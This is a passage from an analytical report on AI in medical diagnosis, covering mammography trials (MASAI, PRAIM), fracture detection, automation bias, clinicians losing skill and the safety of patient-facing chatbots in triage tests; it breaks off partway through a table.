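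More legislation would do little about this last problem. A hospital that ignores its present duties could ignore new ones just as easily, and a regulator with two specialists cannot inspect every radiology department. For diagnostic software in the EU, funding inspectors and strictly requiring hospitals to report failures would probably protect patients sooner than another national strategy.

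## What trials and incident reports show about AI diagnosis

Kluge claimed in Lisbon that AI already works in diagnosis and that people are harmed when governance lags behind it. Large studies support the first claim for breast screening, which is only one of the many uses his figures covered. The second claim is harder to test, because a study can show that a tool has become less accurate without showing that anyone was injured, and a hospital that isn't looking for injuries will rarely connect one to its software.

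### The systems named in Lisbon

Kluge said the image analysis in Coimbra, which looks for fractures and chest diseases, reduces waiting times in primary care and emergency departments. His wording suggests that the clinician makes the final diagnosis. He did not name the product, cite an evaluation of it, or give figures for time saved or fractures missed. Shorter waits benefit patients, but measuring them does not show whether the diagnoses are right.

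Portugal's health inspectorate, the Inspeção-Geral das Atividades em Saúde, audited hospitals' use of AI in 2024 and early 2025. *Resultados da Atividade Inspetiva em 2025* (2025) gives results for 36 hospital bodies. Only eight assessed AI's impact on care, 15 had plans for managing its risks, and three told patients when they were dealing with an AI system. The inspectors didn't report how many of the 36 used AI at all, and those that didn't use it would have had nothing to assess. They also published no results for individual hospitals, so Coimbra's local health unit, which was within the audit's scope, may be one of the eight.

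A Spanish study, *Reliability and validity of an artificial intelligence-assisted system*, tested software on chest and bone X-rays in an emergency department. The software was good at finding fractures and significantly improved the emergency doctors' diagnoses. But it detected only 60% of dislocations and 25% of cases of fluid in a joint. A doctor who knows this can use the software for fractures without relying on it to rule out a dislocation.

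The other example given in Lisbon was breast screening in Türkiye. *Diagnostic capabilities of artificial intelligence as an additional reader*, a study in a Turkish university's repository, examined AI that reads screening mammograms (breast X-rays) alongside the usual readers. When the AI sorted examinations by risk, sensitivity was 72% and specificity, the share of healthy women correctly cleared, was 93%. Those figures apply to the software and screening programme in that study. Anyone judging Türkiye's national system would need the same figures for it and would have to know who decides when the software and the radiologist disagree.

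### The Swedish randomised trial

The strongest European evidence that AI helps comes from a Swedish trial called MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence). Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to screening with AI or to ordinary screening, in which two radiologists read every mammogram. In the AI group, software scored each examination's risk from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read the examinations that scored 10, and one read the rest. The software also marked suspicious areas, but radiologists made the decisions.

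*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reports that radiologists in the AI group found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 in the other group, and had 44% fewer mammograms to read. Finding more cancers doesn't by itself prove that the women were better off, because some of the extra cancers might never have made them ill. So the researchers also counted interval cancers, which screening misses and doctors diagnose before the next screening is due. These cancers tend to be more aggressive.

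In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues report 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* gives the numbers as 82 and 93 and announces "fewer missed cancer cases" in its headline. But a difference of 11 could easily be chance, as the results are compatible with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers with AI to 18% more. The researchers designed the trial to test whether AI was at most 20% worse on this measure, and AI met that standard. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* also describes the reduction as non-significant.

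Sensitivity rose from 73.8% to 80.5% with AI, which is unlikely to be chance, while specificity was 98.5% in both groups. The rise came mostly from about 76 extra cancers found at screening, and much less from the 11 fewer interval cancers, which appeared later. If the 82 interval cancers in the AI group were 19.5% of its total, that group had about 420 cancers, of which screening found about 338. The same calculation for the other group gives about 355 cancers, of which screening found about 262.

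Because women were assigned to the two groups at random, both groups should have had about the same number of cancers at the start. Some of the extra diagnoses were probably tumours that would otherwise have been found at the next screening or later, and finding them early may help. Others may be overdiagnosed cancers, which would never have troubled the woman but are treated anyway. The expert panel thinks the benefit is real because most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. Sánchez is more cautious, noting that the trial did not measure overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer. This caution seems right, because an overdiagnosed cancer could also be small and confined to the breast.

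A hospital that buys the software now may not get the version the trial tested. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compared MASAI's version, 1.7, with version 2.1 on past mammograms. Version 2.1 gave its top score to 93.5% of the cancers found by screening, up from 87.1%. The share hardly changed for interval cancers, at 44.5% and 45.0%. This update seems to have been an improvement, but nobody can run a two-year trial for each new version, so somebody has to check updates another way.

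### Routine use in Germany

The PRAIM study examined how AI performed in everyday work within Germany's national breast screening programme. In *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025) analysed the results of 461,818 women at 12 sites, where 119 radiologists read the mammograms. The software, Vara, tags examinations that look clearly normal. If a radiologist judges an examination normal but the software rates it highly suspicious, the software shows an alert to prompt a second look, which the radiologist can reject. If either of the two radiologists reading an examination finds it suspicious, a group of radiologists meets to decide whether to call the woman back for more tests.

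| | MASAI | PRAIM |
|---|---|---|
| Who decided whether to use AI | Chance | The radiologists, for each examination |
| Women analysed | 105,915 | 461,818 |
| Cancers found at screening per 1,000 women, with and without AI | 6.4 and 5.0 | 6.7 and 5.7, after statistical adjustment |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women, with and without AI | 1.55 and 1.76 | Not known when the study appeared |

In a randomised trial with about 53,000 women in each group, women with dense breasts, a family history or unrecorded risks are spread almost evenly between the groups. If the groups' results then differ by more than chance would explain, AI is very probably the cause. PRAIM did not randomise women. Radiologists could see the "normal" tag in their work lists before they chose how to read an examination. Some read the tagged examinations in the AI viewer and switched to their usual software for the rest,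 partly because the AI viewer at first lacked a useful zoom function. As a result, the AI group had a larger share of easy cases. Eisemann and colleagues call this "severe selection bias" and had to change their analysis plan.

The researchers corrected for this by giving most weight to examinations that were about equally likely to be read with or without AI, judging by the software's tag and the radiologists involved. Before the correction, radiologists using AI found 6.4 cancers and called back 44.5 women per 1,000 screened, compared with 6.0 and 38.4 without AI. After the correction, the increase in cancers found was more than twice as large, and radiologists using AI called back slightly fewer women (37.4 per 1,000, compared with 38.3). The method is respectable, and when the researchers tested it on a placebo comparison, where AI could have had no effect, it found almost none. But it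 can only correct for differences that the researchers knew about and recorded.

Unlike MASAI, PRAIM covered many sites and five makes of X-ray machine, and it showed how radiologists respond to alerts. They saw 2,233 alerts and accepted 1,077, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses. Eisemann and colleagues say screening would otherwise have missed these cancers, though the second radiologist might have caught a few. The radiologists also found 20 cancers in examinations the software had tagged as normal.

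In a separate calculation, the researchers assumed that nobody read the tagged examinations. This would have cut the reading work by 57%, and the AI group would still have had 16.7% more cancers found than the control group. No radiologist worked this way, so these figures are projections.

More than half of the additional cancers in PRAIM were ductal carcinoma in situ, abnormal cells that have not spread beyond the milk ducts and in some women never will. Their detection rate rose from 0.8 to 1.4 per 1,000 women. The rise in invasive cancers, from 4.8 to 5.2 per 1,000, could have been due to chance. Overdiagnosis is therefore a greater concern in PRAIM than in MASAI, and the follow-up on interval cancers would help show whether it occurred.

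*Trustworthy AI in Health*, a policy brief by Colbert, Druga and colleagues for Global Health Hub Germany, objects that Vara's maker co-funded the study and that some of its employees co-wrote it. The brief also criticises the company for evaluating its software in-house, with no independent audit. This is a good reason for another team to repeat the study, though MASAI, which public bodies and cancer charities funded, found a gain of similar size with a different product. The brief also states that women were not told about the AI, but Eisemann and colleagues write that every site informed them.

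Randomised trials have tested AI in colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera, as well as in breast screening. Sánchez describes a trial with 685 patients in which software highlighted possible growths during colonoscopy. The share of patients in whom doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, rose from 40.4% to 54.8%. In another trial, with 1,058 patients, it rose from 20.3% to 29.1%. Neither trial measured whether fewer patients later developed cancer.

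Kluge's statement that "the technology is working" is therefore a fair summary of these uses, but it doesn't extend to a fracture tool, risk score or chatbot that nobody has tested in the same way.

### New hospitals and small groups of patients

Software that performs well in one place may do worse in another where the machines, patients or usual practice differ. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) gives a clear example. The team, which included Google staff, first tested Google's mammography software on 115,973 past examinations from five British screening services. The software found 54% of the cancers, while the first human reader had found 44%. Both figures are low because the researchers also counted cancers that appeared over the next 39 months.

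In 2023, researchers ran the AI software live on mammograms at 12 London sites but did not use its results in the women's care. In the first weeks, it flagged 11.3% of women for recall at one of the two screening services involved, compared with 3.8% for the first human reader. At the other service, the rates were 12.3% and 5.3%. The researchers had set the software's threshold for suspicion using data from 2016, and the 2023 mammograms were different. After they reset the threshold, the software's rates fell to 6.7% and 10%, still above the human readers' 4.7%.

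The software still ranked examinations by likelihood of cancer as well as before, but the cut-off for flagging them was in the wrong place. This error produced false alarms, not missed tumours. For every 10,000 women at the first service, the software would have flagged about 1,130, compared with the 380 flagged by a radiologist. Other radiologists would have had to review those cases, and some healthy women would probably have had an anxious wait and further tests. The new equipment may have contributed to the error. In the earlier, larger part of the study, the software flagged 10.9% of women whose mammograms came from a newer model of one manufacturer's machine, compared with 6.3% for an older model.

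Software that detects fractures on X-rays can vary in the same way. AuntMinnieEurope's *Dutch-led study shows AI's accuracy for fracture detection* reports on RBfracture, which Bastiaan Van Der Zwart and colleagues tested in three hospitals. They measured the area under the curve, the chance that the software gives a higher score to a random X-ray with a fracture than to a random one without. Guessing would score 0.5 and perfect software 1. The hospitals' overall results were 0.90, 0.91 and 0.95, but at one of them the software did significantly worse on wrists, hands and fingers, which a hospital looking only at the overall score would have missed. The researchers concluded that the software may need testing in each hospital. They could not compare all three hospitals on hips, shoulders or knees because there were too few of those fractures.

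Sánchez's review also includes an older, worse result for a model that hospitals were already using to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. When independent researchers tested the model, its area under the curve was only 0.63.

The evidence on under-represented groups is thinner than the evidence on new sites, and even a large study can include too few people from a minority to show whether a tool fails them. In a study of more than 100,000 people, Kelly and colleagues found no notable differences between the software and the first human reader by age, ethnicity, deprivation or breast density. Among the 1,132 women of mixed ethnicity, however, the software's sensitivity was 4.8 percentage points lower than the human reader's, and the true difference could be anything from zero to 16 points. If cancer was as common in this group as in the whole study, about 20 of these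 women had it, so a single case could account for the entire difference.

PRAIM reported results by age, breast density and whether a woman had been screened before. Colbert and colleagues complain that Vara has published nothing on ethnicity or social background. For breast screening, these studies therefore neither confirm nor rule out the algorithmic bias that Kluge raised. Developers could make bias easier to check for by pooling results from several countries, since no single screening service has enough cancers in its smallest groups.

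### From lower accuracy to injury

The poor results on wrists and the extra alarms in London are measured losses of accuracy. Kluge's example of a patient misdiagnosed by a biased algorithm is a hypothetical risk. To document an injury, someone would have to go back to a woman's old mammogram, find a visible tumour that the software had missed, show that the radiologist would probably have seen it without the software, and establish that being treated later left her worse off. MASAI, PRAIM and the London test were not designed to trace individual injuries.

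A loss of accuracy can still be large enough to make injuries likely, as an invented example shows.

**Illustration: a fall in sensitivity.** A programme screens 10,000 people, of whom 60 have cancer.

| Sensitivity | Cancers found | Cancers missed |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 48 | 12 |
| 70% | 42 | 18 |

The ten-point fall means six more missed cancers (60 × 0.10). It is somewhat larger than the gap between the two groups in MASAI.

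Six more missed cancers may harm fewer than six women, because a tumour can grow so slowly that the next screening finds it in time for the same treatment. Other tumours can spread before the woman notices a lump. Studies of accuracy can't show how many women fall into each group, so MASAI's data on the size and type of interval cancers are valuable. The illustration also leaves out the possibility that radiologists who rely on the software will become worse at spotting what it misses.

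The programme might not notice the change. All six women would have received a normal result, and their cancers would be found one at a time over months or years, perhaps at different hospitals. Even if sensitivity stayed at 80%, the number of missed cancers could easily vary by chance from about 6 to 18 between groups of 10,000, so 18 would look like bad luck. A national programme that combined the results of 20 such centres would be much more likely to detect the problem, provided that they all recorded which software they used.

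### What incident reports can and cannot show

Manufacturers can report only the incidents they hear about. Missed diagnoses are common even without AI, so nobody may think to tell the manufacturer about the six women in the illustration. Sánchez cites an estimate that about 5% of US adults who see a doctor outside hospital experience a diagnostic error, some 12 million people a year.

A small number of reports is therefore weak evidence of safety, especially in the many countries that told WHO/Europe they had no monitoring requirements for AI in health. It isn't evidence of hidden harm either, because good software and rarely used software would also produce few reports.

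A lack of reported harm is more reassuring when researchers have looked for harm. In the MASAI trial, researchers followed women for two years after screening, whether or not anyone suspected a mistake. If the AI method had caused a large increase in missed cancers, they would very probably have seen it. This is good evidence that the method caused no such increase in that programme. A hospital that uses an AI fracture tool but never compares the tool's results with later diagnoses has no similar evidence.

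Product recalls, in which a manufacturer withdraws or corrects its software, are also hard to interpret. A recall shows that somebody found a fault, perhaps before it injured anyone. A company that tests its software every month may issue more recalls than a careless competitor and still have the safer product. Similarly, the stricter monitoring duties that Great Britain introduced in June 2025 could lead to more incident reports even as patients become safer. To compare two products fairly, a regulator would also need to know how many scans each had processed and how hard its users had looked for mistakes.

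### Whether governance changes patients' outcomes

In his claim about the human cost, Kluge compares well-governed AI with badly governed AI. MASAI and PRAIM each compared AI with ordinary screening within one country, and WHO/Europe's survey recorded governments' policies but not patient outcomes, so none of them can show that a country with an AI strategy or a liability standard has fewer missed cancers than one without.

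To find out whether oversight makes AI diagnosis safer, researchers could take hospitals that are about to introduce the same tool and randomly choose which of them test it on local patients and monitor it afterwards. They could then compare missed diagnoses and false alarms in the two groups. This would be better than comparing national cancer figures, because Finland and Tajikistan differ in far more than their AI strategies. The study would evaluate only local testing and monitoring, not governance as a whole, but a health ministry could act on the result.

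The successful studies give Kluge some indirect support because they took place in screening programmes that already had strict procedures. In Germany, a binding national guideline requires two radiologists to read each mammogram independently. In PRAIM, radiologists were also trained before they used the AI, and the company monitored the AI's predictions as they came in. The gains might be smaller in a hospital with none of these safeguards.

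The London test is more direct evidence for monitoring. The researchers noticed the excess alarms after about two weeks because they were comparing the software's recall rate with the radiologists'. A screening service using the same software without that comparison might have kept the wrong threshold for much longer. But this was a local check by people who had the figures and could change the setting, not a national strategy.

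## Whether a clinician's final decision protects patients

Monitoring like that in London can reveal that software raises too many alarms, but it comes too late for a patient who has already received a wrong result. To catch mistakes in time, hospitals rely on a clinician who sees the software's output and makes the final decision. Professional bodies want the law to protect that role, and the AI Act's future duty of human oversight depends on it. In experiments, however, doctors have often accepted incorrect output from software.

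### The case for a human decision

The World Medical Association and organisations of nurses, dentists, pharmacists and physiotherapists told the 2026 World Health Assembly that regulation must ensure that licensed health professionals "retain final clinical authority". Their short statement, *Harmonization of regulatory approaches, governance and standards for data, digital health*, also includes requests for AI education for health workers and for bias checks before AI is used.

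The statement gives few reasons, but several are easy to think of. A doctor can examine the patient and notice that she can't put weight on her leg, even though the software found no fracture. A doctor also answers to the patient and to a professional regulator. And people and machines tend to make different mistakes, so two checks should be better than one. Radiologists in the German screening study did catch some cancers that the software had missed. Suppose software misses 20 of every 100 cancers, and a radiologist reading those 20 scans on her own would find 14. Together they would miss only six, but this assumes that the radiologist reads the scans as carefully as she would without the software.

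### What doctors do when the software is wrong

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence shows that it is wrong. Researchers first described it in aviation. Careful clinicians can develop it too. If fracture software has been right about the last 200 X-rays, agreeing with it about the next one is usually sensible, and the habit does harm only when the software misses something.

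Thomas Dratsch and colleagues showed in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023) how much wrong AI suggestions can reduce radiologists' accuracy. They asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale, with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Sánchez reports that inexperienced radiologists rated 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82% and 46%.

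The experiment shows that wrong advice can mislead radiologists, but not how often it does so in hospitals. The researchers made up the suggestions, no patient depended on the answers, and Sánchez points out that real products are wrong far less often. Rarer errors would mislead doctors less often, though each might be harder to spot after a long run of good advice. Every mammogram also came with a suggestion, so part of the difference may come from good advice improving the radiologists' ratings.

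A later experiment by Taib and colleagues did include readings without AI. Ten British breast-screening readers interpreted 60 examinations with and without AI prompts while the researchers tracked their eye movements. On cancers that the software had missed, the readers' median sensitivity was 71% without AI and 39% with it. They also spent less time looking at those cases with AI, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. They apparently took the lack of a prompt to mean that there was nothing to find.

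At these rates, the radiologist in the example would find about eight of the 20 cancers instead of 14. She would still improve on the software alone, but patients would get little more than half the extra protection the hospital was counting on. The real loss may be smaller, because the study had few readers and deliberately included many software errors.

Experience seems to protect doctors from wrong AI advice in some tasks. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulges in blood vessels) on 20 brain scans. When the software marked an aneurysm that wasn't there, the share of scans that inexperienced readers rated as unremarkable fell from 63% to 23%. Among very experienced readers it stayed at 63%. But each figure comes from only 30 readings, and very experienced radiologists followed wrong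 advice in Dratsch's experiment.

Doctors defer to human experts as well as to AI. Sánchez describes an experiment in which the same wrong advice reduced doctors' accuracy by a similar amount whether they believed it came from AI or a human expert.

Even so, radiologists with AI found more cancers in the Swedish trial. The Radiological Society of North America (RSNA, 2025) also reported an eye-tracking study in which AI made radiologists more accurate and helped them concentrate on suspicious areas. When the software is usually right, patients can benefit overall even though doctors follow some of its mistakes. Automation bias matters most when the software is worse than the hospital believes and the hospital needs doctors to notice.

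### Doctors who consult language models

A language model gives a doctor a diagnosis in fluent prose rather than a mark on an image. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues tested what happens when that diagnosis is wrong. In summer 2025, they gave 44 doctors in Pakistan 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. The doctors could choose whether to consult recommendations from ChatGPT. A randomly chosen half received the recommendations unaltered, and the other half received versions with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

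Doctors given error-free advice scored 85% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73% for those given the flawed advice. They also named the right diagnosis first more often (91% against 76% of cases). Consulting ChatGPT was optional, and about 70% of participants did so, according to NEJM Clinician. The flawed advice contained errors in only half of the cases, so the damage in those cases was probably greater than the average difference. But the trial had no group without AI, so it doesn't show that doctors with an unreliable chatbot do worse than doctors without one.

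Some evidence from real consultations suggests that doctors don't simply copy a chatbot. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial published in 2026, could not reliably distinguish the clinical notes of doctors whose patients had used the chatbot from those of other doctors. The paper calls this compelling evidence against direct copying. The finding is reassuring about routine practice at that clinic, but similar notes can't show whether the doctors would have caught a dangerous mistake.

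### Whether doctors lose skill

Doctors who get used to AI may also become worse at working without it, which would matter whenever the system fails. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) published what they believe is the first evidence of this from routine medical care, in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. In late 2021, four Polish centres began using software that marks possible growths in the bowel, on some days but not others. The researchers compared 795 colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the software arrived with 648 done without it in the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma or cancer fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. Allowing for chance, the true fall could be between 1.6 and 10.5 percentage points.

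The same 19 experienced doctors worked in both periods, but on different patients. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and sex and still found a fall in detection, but they could not adjust for everything that changed. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, partway through the second period, and the centres used the freed capacity to take more patients off their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies in the study, including those done with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. If the additional patients had fewer growths, the detection rate would have fallen even if the doctors had lost no skill.

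Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggested in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths* that the heavier workload could have tired the doctors, but the extra examinations may only have replaced screening ones. His stronger objection is that three months is a short time for doctors with an average of 27 years' experience to lose a skill. They may just have changed their habits and looked less carefully on days without the software. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, notes that the study did not report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which would have helped test this.

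The results with AI are also puzzling, because an earlier trial had found that this product raised detection by about a fifth. With the software on, doctors in Poland found growths in 25.3% of patients, compared with 28.4% before it was introduced, though that difference could be due to chance. Either the software helped less in Poland, or the doctors had become less attentive even while using it, or the patients had fewer growths to find. The number of advanced adenomas (growths that matter more for cancer risk) found per examination did not change.

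In a published reply to critics, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori called their work "hypothesis-generating" and asked for better trials. The closest thing to a replication is a Norwegian study by Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, which followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. It counted examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 mm, so the detection rates in the two countries are not directly comparable.

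| Share of examinations with a finding | Poland, 19 experienced doctors | Norway, 6 experienced doctors | Norway, 7 less experienced doctors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI, before its introduction | 28.4% | 28.3% | 31.9% |
| With AI | 25.3% | 26.7% | 39.5% |
| Without AI, afterwards | 22.4% | 27.2% | 36.3% |

Pedersen and colleagues found no significant loss of skill in either group. Less experienced doctors found more polyps with AI, but they kept almost none of that gain after they stopped using it, once the results were adjusted for differences between patients. The Norwegian doctors had stopped using the software before the last measurement, whereas the Polish doctors were still using it on other days. Pedersen and colleagues therefore suggest that any loss of skill may be temporary.

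The Norwegian trial doesn't rule out a real loss of skill, though. For the experienced doctors, its margin of error allows a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, nearly as large as the one in the Polish study. These doctors also found no more polyps with AI than without it. They may have largely ignored the software, in which case having it was unlikely to reduce their skill.

Other studies are more encouraging but no more conclusive. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that doctors who had trained with AI later performed better on quality measures, but it included only six doctors. A Japanese team saw no decline over three years in detection without AI, but wrote in *Reply to Henry and East* (2026) that the studies on loss of skill differ too much to allow definite conclusions.

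### What training and design can change

In demanding that every country train its health workers, Kluge assumes that training helps them question AI. Such training might resemble the 20-hour course that Qazi's 44 doctors had taken, which covered what language models can do, how to write instructions for them, and how to evaluate their answers critically. That is much more than the short online course that might satisfy the EU's literacy rule. Wrong advice still misled the doctors, but all of them had taken the course, so untrained doctors might have done even worse.

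Another trial, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, also recruited only doctors with AI training, 60 in total. To measure a course's effect, researchers would have to randomly assign doctors to take it or not, then show both groups the same wrong advice. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026) cites work suggesting that language models give more help to doctors who have had training. A course could therefore teach doctors to make better use of good advice without protecting them from bad advice.

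WHO/Europe praised Finland in November 2025 for investing in AI training for health workers, but cited no evidence that trained workers catch more mistakes. The European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy has published a curriculum on the safe use of AI, which also addresses the problem of doctors who dislike the software and ignore its good advice.

Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter with the same title as the Polish study, recommend that doctors regularly practise with the AI switched off to preserve their skills. They also want hospitals to measure doctors' performance separately with and without AI. They argue that doctors can reasonably practise a task less once software does it reliably, provided they can still cope when it fails. The proposals are sensible, but nobody knows how much practice would be enough. Yuichi Mori, who co-wrote both the Polish and the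 Norwegian studies, told Scientific American that there is "no established solution against deskilling right now".

Warnings and better design may reduce automation bias. In their reply, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori cite an experiment in which Kunar and Watson found that drawing attention to the fallibility of detection software helped people find cancers. Dratsch told RSNA that making users feel accountable for their decisions can reduce the bias. Explanations are less certain to help. Sánchez warns that a persuasive one may make doctors trust the software more without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones.

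Letting doctors decide before they see the software's assessment is a more promising design. The alerts in the German screening study worked this way, and radiologists rejected about half of them, so they evidently did not follow the alerts automatically. But the software's "normal" tags were visible from the start, so the design gave less protection against cancers the software missed.

### When checking costs time or accuracy

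A doctor who examined every case as if the software did not exist would avoid automation bias, but the hospital would save no time. This problem is worse for some tasks than others. A mark on an image is quick to check because the doctor only has to look at one spot. *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer* (2026) puts the time AI adds to a colonoscopy at 9 to 34 seconds. AuntMinnie reports that in the British eye-tracking study, mammograms with four or more prompts took 34 seconds to read, compared with 25 for those with none. Some of that difference may reflect harder cases.

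Checking the marks won't reveal a tumour that the software left unmarked, so the doctor still has to search the whole image. The Swedish trial kept this search but saved reading time by having one radiologist instead of two read most examinations.

Sánchez argues that checking a diagnosis a language model has written in fluent prose takes much the same reasoning as reaching one independently, so the model may save a doctor little time. Careful checking still provides a second opinion, but a doctor who only skims the answer may miss its mistakes.

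In some tasks, the doctor's involvement may make the result worse. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave 50 American doctors difficult written cases. Doctors with access to the language model GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, and those without it 74%. GPT-4 on its own scored 92%. Goh and colleagues suggested that some doctors had dismissed correct answers that contradicted their first impression, which would be the opposite of automation bias, but the study did not test this. Language models have improved a great deal since then, so the gap could now be wider. But a written case already contains the facts that a doctor would have to get from a frightened or confused patient, so the result doesn't show that a model could run a clinic.

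For a narrow task, a health service can test a system thoroughly and then let it work alone. Sánchez describes a trial of software that screens people with diabetes for eye disease without a specialist checking the images. Among 900 people, it detected 87% of those with the disease and correctly cleared 91% of those without it. Requiring a specialist to confirm every result would remove much of the benefit where specialists are scarce. A doctor could still decide on treatment, so the World Medical Association's principle need not require a person to read every image.

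Whether a doctor should have the final say over an AI tool depends on which is right more often when they disagree. Suppose a radiologist and a fracture tool disagree about 100 X-rays. If the radiologist is right about 60 of them, giving her the final decision produces 20 more correct diagnoses than following the tool, but 20 fewer if she is right about only 40. A hospital could find out which is right more often by checking these disagreements against later diagnoses.

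The hospital would learn much less from simply counting how often doctors overrule the software. As Sánchez notes, a rate near zero could mean that the tool is excellent or that doctors are approving its results without checking them. Allan Tucker, another expert quoted by the Science Media Centre, pointed out that doctors could also find it less risky to agree with the AI if they might have to defend overruling it.

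## How safe chatbots are for patients

A patient who asks a chatbot about her fever at home usually has nobody to check the answer, whereas a radiologist can sometimes catch an AI tool's wrong mark on a scan. Half of the countries in WHO's survey had patient chatbots, but the term covers at least three kinds of product, with different risks and legal status.

### Three kinds of chatbot

Health services run assistants that book appointments or give approved information. During the COVID-19 pandemic, WHO and UNICEF ran one called HealthBuddy+ in Europe and Central Asia. It grew to 16 languages and let users report rumours. Speakers in Lisbon described a related service, daily calls to patients about their medication. A call that only reminds a man to take his blood thinner carries little risk. But if he asks whether to take two tablets because he forgot yesterday's, a system that answers is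 giving medical advice.

A symptom checker asks a series of questions, then suggests possible causes and how soon to see a doctor. Ada, a symptom checker from a Berlin company, is certified as a class IIa medical device, so a notified body has audited its maker.

People also consult general-purpose models that no health service chose for them. A patient in Lyon, for example, might describe her rash to ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026), more than 300 million people a week ask it health-related questions.

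Novillo Ortiz's slides list "conversational platforms ('chatbots') for patient assistance" and symptom checkers as separate survey categories. Booking and information assistants clearly count as chatbots. Ada probably counts as a symptom checker, though a ministry could have put it in either category. Private use of ChatGPT is probably in neither, because governments did not introduce it. Euronews names Spain as a country with established chatbots, but that doesn't show which kind. Kluge's figure therefore provides little information about the general-purpose models that researchers have studied most.

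### The Oxford-led study

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues tested what happens when ordinary people ask a language model for medical advice. Between August and October 2024, they asked 1,298 adults in the UK to imagine having the symptoms described in written scenarios. In one, a 20-year-old student suddenly gets a severe headache at the cinema. Participants named the conditions they had considered and chose one of five courses of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Three doctors had agreed on the right course of action for each of the ten scenarios, and four others had listed the relevant conditions.

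The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of three models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group. The control group could use whatever they would normally use at home, mostly internet search or their own knowledge. The researchers also gave the complete scenarios directly to the models.

On their own, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and the right course of action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and the right course of action in less than 44.2%. The control group chose the right course of action about as often as the people using models, but its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high.

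Participants lost the benefit of the models' knowledge at two stages. First, many left out important symptoms, as in the first message of 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely. As a result, a relevant condition came up in only 66% to 73% of conversations, depending on the model. Second, participants had to choose among the models' suggestions, and one explained a choice by writing that "the AI seemed pretty confident". The models suggested about two conditions per conversation, of which 34% were right. Of the conditions that participants finally listed, 39% were right, hardly better than if they had picked from the suggestions at random.

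The models were also inconsistent. Two people described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar words. One got the advice to lie down in a dark room, and the other got the correct advice to seek emergency care.

The participants were not ill, and each received £2.25. A person with a real headache might describe it better because she can feel it, or worse because she is frightened. All three models are also now old, but the study gives a reason not to assume that better models have solved the problem. Bean and colleagues compared their results with the models' scores on medical exam questions about the same conditions. In several cases, a model scored above 80% while its users succeeded less than 20% of the time. A newer model's higher exam score is therefore weak evidence that its users make better decisions. Simulated patients also got better results than the real participants,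 and their results predicted the real ones poorly.

### Tests on emergencies

In January 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a separate space in ChatGPT for health questions. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 60 cases written by clinicians. The researchers ran each case in 16 versions, changing details such as the patient's gender or a relative's comments, and collected 960 answers. ChatGPT Health rated 52% of emergencies as less urgent than they were. It rated only 35% of non-urgent cases correctly and recommended too much care for the rest. Ramaswamy said it did well in textbook emergencies such as strokes and severe allergic reactions, according to Digital Health's *ChatGPT Health fails to flag over 50% of medical emergencies*.

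The 52% is a poor guide to how often chatbots miss emergencies. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* that it comes from four written cases, two of asthma and two of diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. Each case had 16 versions, giving 64 answers. Of these, 33 understated the urgency, including 28 in the asthma cases.

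In the original test, the chatbot also had to choose one of four lettered answers, from "monitor at home" to "emergency department now", and could not ask questions. Fraile Navarro and colleagues gave the standard version of each case to six newer models: GPT-5.3 Instant, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They varied the wording of the case and the form of the answer. For the four emergencies, the table gives the share of answers that were not urgent enough.

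| | Answer as a letter | Answer in prose |
|---|---|---|
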